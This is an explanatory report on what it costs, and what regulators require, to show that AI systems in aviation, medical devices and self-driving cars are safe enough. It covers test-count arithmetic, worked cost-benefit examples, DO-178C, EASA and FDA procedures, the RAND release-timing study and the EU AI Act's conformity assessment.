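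A realistic test might cost $50, including computing, case preparation and the opinions of two doctors. If each test costs c, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p costs about 3c/p. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower therefore costs ten times as much.

| Failure rate to show, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests | Cost at $1.44 per test | Cost at $50 per test |
|---|---|---|---|
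| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 299 | $430 | $15,000 |
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 2,995 | $4,300 | $150,000 |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 30,000 | $43,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 300,000 | $430,000 | $15 million |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3 million | $4.3 million | $150 million |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion | $4.3 billion | $150 billion |

### Documentation, fees and development

The cost of documentation rises much more slowly. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018), a post by the safety researcher Philip Koopman on his blog Better Embedded System SW, gives figures from a report apparently issued in 2009 by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The report drew on industry experience to estimate how many lines of code an engineer completes per day at each of aviation's assurance levels, counting time spent on reviews and paperwork. The last column below converts this to labour, assuming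 220 working days a year.

| Assurance level and worst effect of failure | Tolerated failure rate per flight hour | Lines per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 to 12 | 38 to 152 |
| B, hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 8 to 20 | 23 to 57 |
| C, major | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 15 to 40 | 11 to 30 |
| D, minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 25 to 64 | 7 to 18 |

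Between levels D and A, the tolerated failure rate falls by a factor of a million, but the labour rises only five- to eightfold. At a fixed price per test, testing would cost a million times more. This partly explains why regulators accept disciplined development as evidence for the most critical software. The figures are a poor guide to the cost of a neural network, because most of the work goes into data rather than code.

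*Coverity risk mitigation for DO178C*, an undated paper from Synopsys, which sells code-checking tools, puts the cost of certification at $25 to $100 per line of code, and up to double that for the most critical code. The paper gives no explanation for these figures. At $100 per line, certifying a 100,000-line program would cost $10 million.

In medicine, the regulator's fee is a small part of the total cost. The US Food and Drug Administration's fees, listed in its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, depend on the route to market. A 510(k) is for a device similar to one already on sale, a De Novo request is for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard fee.

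| Cost | Amount | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA fee, 510(k) | $28,653 | Fiscal year 2027 | Official fee |
| FDA fee, De Novo | $191,020 | Fiscal year 2027 | Official fee |
| FDA fee, premarket approval | $636,732 | Fiscal year 2027 | Official fee |
| Developing a 510(k) device | $31 million | 2010 | Survey of over 200 companies |
| Developing a device that needs premarket approval | $94 million | 2010 | Same survey |
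| Developing a complex therapeutic device | $522 million | 2022 | Cost model that includes failed projects and the cost of capital |

The survey figures come from *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, and the last row comes from *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022). In the latter's model, FDA submission and review accounts for 0.5% of the cost, or about $2.6 million, and development before clinical trials accounts for 85%. These totals cover designing the product as well as proving that it works, so only part of each is the cost of evidence. They also describe physical devices more than software. The EU has no single official price to compare with the FDA's, because each notified body sets its own fees for conformity assessment.

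### A worked decision

In a hypothetical example, an AI makes a million decisions a year. These are worth $2 million a year before subtracting losses from failures, each of which costs $10,000. The developer believes there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is 10<sup>-6</sup> per decision and a 10% chance that it is 10<sup>-3</sup>. Each test costs $50.

The break-even failure rate is the one at which harm cancels the benefit:

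$2,000,000 / (1,000,000 × $10,000) = 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>

The good version, with a failure rate of 10<sup>-6</sup>, fails once a year and is worth $1.99 million. The bad version fails 1,000 times, does $10 million of harm and loses $8 million overall. Releasing without testing is worth $991,000 on average (0.9 × $1.99 million − 0.1 × $8 million). If the developer knew which version it had, it would release only the good one and expect $1.79 million. Testing therefore can't be worth more than the difference, $800,000.

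Suppose that the developer requires n tests without a failure and abandons the system if it sees one. The expected value of the first year is then

0.9 × (1 − 10<sup>-6</sup>)<sup>n</sup> × $1.99 million − 0.1 × (1 − 10<sup>-3</sup>)<sup>n</sup> × $8 million − $50 × n

| Failure-free tests required | Chance that the bad version passes | Expected value before testing costs | Cost of tests | Net value |
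|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $991,000 | $0 | $991,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | $1,495,000 | $50,000 | $1,445,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | $1,746,000 | $150,000 | $1,596,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.25% | $1,778,000 | $300,000 | $1,478,000 |
| 15,000 | Almost 0 | $1,764,000 | $750,000 | $1,014,000 |
| 30,000 | Almost 0 | $1,738,000 | $1,500,000 | $238,000 |

The first 3,000 tests add about $605,000 of value after subtracting their cost. The next 3,000 add $32,000 of value before subtracting their cost of $150,000. The best number of tests is about 2,700, but any number between 2,000 and 4,000 gives a net value within $30,000 of the best, so the developer does not need to know the inputs exactly. Beyond about 6,000 tests, the value falls even before subtracting the cost, because the good version also has a small chance of failing a long series of tests.

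An assessor who ignored the developer's prior belief and asked for a demonstration of the break-even rate at 95% confidence would require 15,000 tests, which would use up nearly the whole gain. The shorter test is enough here only because the developer is sure that the rate is either very low or quite high. If the 10% chance were of a rate of 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, 3,000 tests would miss it 41% of the time. But a system with that rate loses only $1 million a year, and no amount of testing at $50 a test would pay for itself. Testing is also worth less when the developer is more confident beforehand. A developer who was 99% sure of the good version should run only about 430 tests, and would gain less than $6,000 from them.

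Delay can cost more than the tests. If the system will be obsolete on a fixed date a year from now, the developer loses a twelfth of the system's value, about $145,000, for each month spent testing. A test of 3,000 cases that took more than four months would leave the developer worse off than releasing the system untested.

### When a failure can kill

To use the same method for fatal failures, an authority needs a money value for reducing the risk of death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the value for analyses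 with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

If one failure in 100 in the invented example kills someone, each failure costs $142,000 on average, leaving other costs aside, and the break-even rate falls to 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Releasing the system untested would lose an expected $12.3 million. The best test is about 5,600 cases long. The harm per failure is fourteen times as great, but the best test is only twice as long, because every 2,300 further cases without a failure cut the bad version's chance of passing by a factor of ten.

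The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, but no payment restores a person who has died. Irreversible harm also rules out a cheaper way to learn that a system is bad, which is to deploy it and withdraw it after the first failure. In the original example, the bad version would fail about once in every 1,000 decisions, or once every nine hours. An operator that noticed the first failure at once could withdraw the system after losing $10,000. Finding a failure by testing would take 1,000 tests on average and cost $50,000. An operator could defend learning from deployment when harm shows quickly and money can repair it. But if a prescribing AI failed at the same rate and its errors took four weeks to appear, the bad version would have made about 77 errors by the time the first one appeared.

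### Harm to people who get no benefit

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, so its result doesn't depend on who bears the harm. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses may reach a different result, because its share of the harm depends on liability law and insurance. If it kept the whole $2 million benefit but bore only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss, it would earn $1 million a year even from the bad version. No test result could then change its decision, so it would have no financial reason to test. An authority should therefore count the full harm, including harm to people who never use the system.

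Counting the full harm does not show who bears it, so Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes separate thresholds instead of one total. A self-driving car would have to be no worse than human drivers overall and not raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users. Once it was better than human drivers overall, it could still be held back for putting pedestrians at higher risk, but not to wait for a lower overall rate. These thresholds make testing more expensive. At $50 a test, showing a rate below 10<sup>-3</sup> would cost about $150,000 for each group.

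One critic quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as self-driving trials have had, though he grants that the two are not strictly parallel. The death count is also a weak argument by itself, since drug trial monitors compare deaths with a control group. But patients in a trial have agreed to take part and hope to benefit, unlike a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi.

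### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires many employers and operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes its definition from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory.

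HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into arithmetic. Its inspectors divide the cost of a measure by its benefit and compare the result with a disproportion factor, which is at least 1 and rises with the risk. The checklist works through a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. For deaths, the benefit of removing the risk is

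20 × £1,336,800 × 10<sup>-5</sup> × 25 = £6,684

Injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE thinks the disproportion factor in this case is unlikely to be more than 10, so it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend up to about £93,000. The value per death dates from 2003, so a company would have to update it before using the method today.

In the invented $10,000 example, this rule would require more testing than a plain comparison of costs and benefits would. The second batch of 3,000 tests costs $150,000 and prevents about $47,000 of expected harm, so it costs about 3 times as much as the harm it prevents. With a factor of 10, an inspector could still insist on it. A third batch would cost the same but prevent only about $2,400 of expected harm, a ratio of over 60, so the developer could refuse it.

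HSE does not let companies use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid established good practice or a legal duty, or to justify an intolerable risk. It also warns that the inputs can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a company whose ratio of costs to benefits exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that has not made a compelling case.

Ashmore links the rule to software testing with an example. An accident can happen if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails. The mechanical backup has a failure rate of 10<sup>-2</sup> and the third component 10<sup>-5</sup>. If engineers give the software an implausible rate such as 10<sup>-31</sup>, as he says some do, they will spend their money on the third component. If the evidence supports only 10<sup>-2</sup> for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10<sup>-4</sup>,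 even assuming independence, and the money should go there. So a test that doesn't change the release decision can still be worth its cost if it shows which part to improve.

The HSE checklist includes only costs to the company. Read literally, it leaves out the people who go without a safer product while the company gathers evidence.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many lives could be lost on American roads by delaying the sale of self-driving cars until they are much safer than human drivers. They modelled 500 scenarios for how the cars might spread and improve, and compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

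RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
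| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early release saves more lives because adoption begins 20 years sooner and because, in the model, cars improve faster as they drive more miles. Over 15 years, releasing early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, according to the passages of the study quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over the long term, it saved more in all of them. The two policies saved nearly the same number of lives only when cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and states that this did not influence the work.

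The first cars would save very few of these lives. In 2025, 36,640 people died on US roads. At that rate, cars that were 10% safer and drove 1% of all miles would save about 37 people a year, while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of miles would save about 26,000. The case for early release therefore depends on how much the cars improve and how widely they are adopted afterward.

Slotkin makes a newer version of the argument in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), claiming that people's inflated view of their own driving slows the adoption of vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

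### Early accidents can set the technology back

Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the cars should probably be released when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

The RAND totals give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. Suppose a backlash would end self-driving cars for good, so that early release saved nobody, and that waiting carried no such risk. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%, because 53% of the 1.1 million lives it could save is about 580,000, the number saved by waiting. A less severe backlash would have to be even more likely. The 47% figure depends on the accuracy of the 1.1 million estimate.

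The collapse of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suggests that an accident can destroy a firm without stopping its rivals. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, California suspended the company's permits, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors has lost more than $8 billion on the venture. Cruise added to the damage by filing a false report that left out the dragging, which it later admitted. Waymo, its main competitor, kept expanding. By 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles and had driven at least 200 million miles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, though it faced political resistance in New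 York and Washington.

### The improvement may not come

Koopman and Widen (2024) respond to the RAND study in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. They argue that early release may expose today's road users to extra risk for the sake of future ones, so anyone who counts the future benefit should discount it for the chance that it never arrives. If the cars in RAND's early scenario stayed 10% safer than human drivers instead of becoming 90% safer, they would save roughly 120,000 lives rather than 1.1 million. Waiting would then be better, provided that developers could reach near-perfection without wide release.

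Recent evidence on that condition is mixed. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers in the places where it operates. If that is right, Waymo made most of the improvement with a fleet that drives a tiny fraction of American miles, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible, and further delay would now withhold a much safer car rather than a slightly safer one. But more driving does not guarantee that a fault disappears. In December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year, including five times after the company said it had updated the software to prevent this.

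Safer cars can also fail to reduce deaths if people travel more. Koopman points out that cheap robotaxi rides are likely to increase miles driven. If cars were 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in travel would cancel the gain. The RAND model did include different amounts of driving.

Koopman and Widen also explain how a 10% advantage could be illusory. New robotaxis have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A fleet could beat the average car by 10% because of this feature, even if its driving software made it more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. They add that death rates in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a poorly matched comparison could easily hide a 10% difference or create a false one.

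Measuring a difference that small would also take far too long. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for test driving, confirming that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take about 51 billion miles, at 95% confidence and 80% power. Waymo's 200 million miles are 0.4% of that. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about two fatal accidents in that distance, too few for a reliable comparison even with a much safer car. Koopman told The New Republic that it would take a billion miles to find out. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed a given safety threshold. An authority that adopted their 10% rule would therefore have to judge cars by injuries or minor crashes, despite the doubts about inferring deaths from them.

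## What regulators in aviation, medicine, road transport and the EU ask for

Applicants have to present their evidence in a form that their regulator accepts, and that form varies by field. Aviation authorities audit how engineers built a system. The US medical regulator usually compares a new device with an older one. American road law leaves certification to the manufacturer, and the EU's AI Act leaves it to the provider for most of the uses it lists as high-risk. Very few of these rules specify an acceptable failure rate for the AI itself, so the applicant usually has to propose one.

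### The software audit in aviation

The FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe approve aircraft and their equipment. For software, both accept DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee, as a way to show that a product meets their rules. It gives each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure. Level D has 26 objectives and level A has 71, while level E has none. The developer has to do the following work and keep records of it for auditors:

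1. Engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the software.
2. They refine these until a programmer could write code from them.
3. They write the code and record which requirement each part of it implements.
4. They test the program against every requirement, including with abnormal inputs.
5. At levels A to C, they measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. A gap means either that a test is missing or that the program contains code no requirement asked for.

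The audit produces no failure rate, since authorities rely on the discipline of this work instead.

Code coverage is one of the checks that stop working for a learned model, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains. Suppose a conventional program contains the rule "if the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centre line, warn the pilot". A test with the aircraft 2 metres away never runs the warning, so the engineers see a gap and add another test. But the runway network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph gives 100% coverage without showing whether the network works on wet or dark runways.

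Engineers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft, and the conversion can change its outputs slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, note that engineers can check the converted network only after integrating it into the larger system. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page about machine learning that traditional design assurance cannot establish the safety of machine learning systems.

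### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's answer is learning assurance, the planned work by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. EASA has described it in a series of concept papers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer has to show that:

- the data suit the operating conditions, with accurate labels and no critical gaps
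- records trace each version of the model from the raw data through training to the final weights
- the model meets its performance requirements on independent data
- a numerical bound limits how badly the model could do on new inputs
- conversion to the aircraft's computer has not degraded the model.

The numerical bound adds statistics to what is otherwise an audit of the process. The simplest bound comes from the failure-free formula. If the network makes no errors on 100,000 independent test images, its failure rate is below 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per image at 95% confidence, provided the images are a fair sample of operating conditions. This would be useful evidence for an advisory system, but it is tens of thousands of times too weak for a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> per landing.

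EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B, and it will accept only models that developers train on labelled examples before installation. It does not lower a learned component's assigned level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system. The runway network is at level A, so EASA would not consider it at this stage, however well it performed.

EASA also classifies systems by how they share work with people. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting a person, Level 2 systems as taking decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention. Unlike the software levels, which depend on how severe a failure would be, these levels measure autonomy. A Level 1 display could still need a strict software level if a pilot would act on a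 wrong reading. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

None of this is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to write these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026 AVweb reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its replies or the second proposal.

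The proposal is also how the EU's AI Act reaches aviation. The Act amends the EU's main aviation law (through Article 108) rather than applying its high-risk requirements directly to aircraft, and EASA describes the proposal as its response to those requirements.

In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules) (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. Until the rules are final, EASA can approve individual products under special conditions, which are extra requirements written for one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager said a system for detecting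 other air traffic might be certified early in 2026.

### The joint standard and the FAA's doubts

SAE, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, a European one, are writing a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C. SAE will publish it as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. It adds a stage for specifying, training and verifying the model before the usual software and hardware work, and leaves DO-178C in force for the code that runs the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 for companion documents on example uses and reinforcement learning. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed how to handle A and B.

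The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. An applicant proposes a way to show compliance, and the agency records what it accepts in an "issue paper" for that project. Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted the network's design and operating conditions, a description of the training data and process, and test results. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

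The choice of function probably made the demonstration much easier. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers can presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any input. Nobody has an equivalent way to find the right answers for pictures of runways.

The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard focuses on the development process rather than the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. The agency also wants to know how the model behaves on inputs outside its operating conditions.

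Under this approach, regulators ask for evidence that they do not require for conventional software. AIA, the American aerospace trade association, argues that AI should not face stricter safety requirements than conventional systems that pose the same risk. A regulator can accept that principle and still ask for different evidence. Because reviewers cannot check a network's weights as they would check code, they have to rely more on measurements of the finished model.

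But measurement becomes impractical at the strictest levels. A failure-free test would take about 3,000 hours at level D and 300,000 at level C, which simulation may be able to supply, but 30 million at level B and 3 billion at level A. If process evidence is also unconvincing for learned models, neither method can justify using them at levels A and B, which may explain why regulators are starting with the lower levels.

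Paul and colleagues' study of the runway network explores another route to level A, called Overarching Properties. The developer argues that three properties hold, instead of completing a list of process steps. The defined behaviour must be what the aircraft needs, the system must behave as defined in foreseeable conditions, and any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require must not cause unacceptable harm. The last property is hard to show for a network because nobody can identify which parts are not required. The FAA has not adopted the study's approach as a standard method.

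Under EASA's scheme, moving a model to a different computer requires an analysis of which objectives the developer must meet again. The FAA has suggested active monitoring or repeated certification for systems that keep learning in service, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The FAA also sees drones and experimental aircraft, which have lower safety thresholds than airliners, as places to gain experience with AI.

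### Medical devices and evidence from old records

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and it reviews most AI devices through the 510(k) route. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The new device can then serve as the comparison for the next one, so quality could slip a little at each step, as it can in a series of non-inferiority trials that each compare a system with the one before.

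The De Novo and premarket approval routes do not rely on such a comparison, and companies usually run clinical trials for premarket approval. Both routes require "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which the FDA does not define as a number. Reviewers weigh each device's benefits against its risks.

Most early AI medical devices had little clinical evidence behind them. In a 2021 analysis in *Nature Medicine*, Wu and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the companies had reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on data already collected. None of the 54 devices they classed as high-risk had a prospective study, which follows new patients. For 93 devices, the summary did not report testing at more than one site. The companies may have submitted more evidence to the FDA than the summaries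 show. The FDA also authorised most of the AI devices now on its list after 2020, so the analysis does not cover them.

A retrospective study on stored images can measure how often software misreads them, but not how doctors respond to its output. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the supposed AI gave a wrong suggestion. A trial like the Swedish mammography study would detect this effect, but few makers of a moderate-risk device would pay for one unless the regulator required it.

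The prescribing AI would not fit easily into these routes. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so software that orders a drug without a doctor's review would not qualify. It would probably also lack a suitable older device for comparison, which leaves the De Novo route or premarket approval. FDA approval would not be enough, because state law decides who may prescribe.

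### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA has gone further than the aviation authorities in planning for updates. In 2022 Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so that the company can make the planned changes without a new submission. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes.

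For the prescribing AI, such a plan might let the company retrain the model every three months on recent records. Each new version would have to complete 30,000 cases without a dangerous order and do no worse than the old version for any age group. The plan would not cover a version that prescribed a new class of drugs if that changed the device's intended use.

The plan should also cap how many versions the company may try. If the company tested 20 versions that were exactly at the limit, each on fresh cases and with a 5% chance of passing, and released whichever passed, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Reusing the same cases could instead lead developers to tune the model to them.

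In September 2026, a British commission on the regulation of medical AI made recommendations, which are not law. Yesil (2026) reports in *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* that the commission proposed a provisional stage for AI models, named after the "L-plates" that British learner drivers display. A model would first have to prove itself in real clinics under restrictions, and would be monitored throughout its life. Testing in real clinics would address the main weakness of retrospective evidence, which is that a tool that works in a well-funded teaching hospital can fail in a rural clinic. Yesil, a doctor who researches medical AI, objects that hospitals would have to do the monitoring and that the National Health Service lacks the staff and computer systems for it.

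### Road vehicles in the United States and elsewhere

Since the 1960s, American car makers have certified their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards on matters such as brakes and crash protection, and NHTSA does not approve designs before sale. None of these standards covers how well software drives. A company can therefore add driving software to an ordinary car that already meets the standards without federal review of the software. NHTSA acts afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

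A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from some standards, and federal law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would raise the limit to 90,000 and require developers to prepare a safety case. States decide whether the cars may operate on their roads. California requires permits, which allowed it to stop Cruise after the 2023 accident.

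Britain is moving to advance approval of self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. They judge this against principles that include the "careful and competent" driver standard. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and an operator needs a licence if nobody in the car is in charge of it. Ministers can later change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

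Many other countries, including those of the EU, use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before sale. Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested on tracks and public roads. In January 2026, a UN working party completed the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

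China approves automated vehicles through a pilot programme that its industry ministry set up in November 2023. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves but need a driver ready to take over. It restricted them to named roads and maximum speeds, which are the kind of operating conditions a certificate should include.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, contain a rare numerical target. A note to the rules suggests an indicative criterion of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data for cars, buses and lorries. At 30 miles per hour, this is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the US rate for human drivers. Demonstrating the target rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at that speed, which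 is more than four times what Waymo had driven by 2026. The figure is not a pass mark, because the manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

### How a safety case works

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use, can combine miles driven, simulation, proofs and engineering judgment, none of which would be enough alone. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two, using five kinds of step. A safety case for the robotaxi might use them like this:

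| Step | What it does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes "fewer than 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in this district" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The driving software, the emergency monitor and the remote staff are each safe enough |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Crash rates in the simulator stand for crash rates on the road |
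| Calculation or proof | Derives a claim | Failure-free miles give a bound on the crash rate |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a fact to a claim | Logs show how many miles the car has driven |

Each step needs a further claim to justify it. For example, the substitution holds only if the simulator reproduces real crash rates. Reviewers should spend most of their time on claims like this because they look like small details in the diagram. Reviewers can also look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish evidence that a claim is false, such as a crash caused by the software, from a reason to doubt that it has enough support, such as test routes that never pass a school in the afternoon.

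A safety case can miss a fatal danger. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with Knight, argues that people who set out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that supports them, so analysts should try to show that it is unsafe.

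Bloomfield and colleagues' method partly answers this criticism. They suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim, and they include defeaters in the argument so that readers can check how the developer dealt with each one. They also held workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters. Such searches help only if the people doing them have the time, knowledge and independence to find problems the developer may not want found. A regulator that accepts safety cases therefore needs its own engineers who can challenge them, which takes more expertise than auditing a list of completed steps.

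### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides high-risk systems into two main groups. The first is AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. The notified body that assesses the product also checks the AI. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. For nearly all of these uses, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database.

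Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards the European Commission has officially recognised for the Act. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. This category excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check at a door.

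The runway network, the robotaxi and the prescribing AI would not go through the Annex III procedure. Aircraft and road vehicles have their own approval laws, and the EU will add the Act's requirements to those. In Europe, the prescribing AI would be a medical device that a notified body has to assess. Self-assessment therefore mostly applies to systems that make decisions about people, whose errors may deny someone a job or a loan without causing an accident that can be investigated.

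The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not set their values. Two companies selling similar recruitment software could choose a 1% and a 10% rate of wrongly rejecting qualified candidates, and each could declare that its product conforms. An authority may later challenge a company's choice if it notices it.

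The Act's rule for updates is similar to the FDA's. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as substantial.

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the EU has postponed these requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the harmonised standards were late. The delay gives providers time to prepare, but also lets them sell such systems for another 16 months without meeting the high-risk requirements.

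### The first testing schemes

Certification companies have started selling assessments before the rules apply. In October 2026 BSI, the British standards body, launched three schemes. The first follows the EU AI Act's procedure for biometric systems, but BSI is not yet a notified body for the Act, so customers can use the scheme only to prepare. The second tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarisers, for correct answers, consistency with the facts and toxic language. The third assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product and awards a certificate and a mark. DEKRA, a German competitor, gained accreditation to assess biometric systems in March 2026 but had not announced that it had been designated a notified body.

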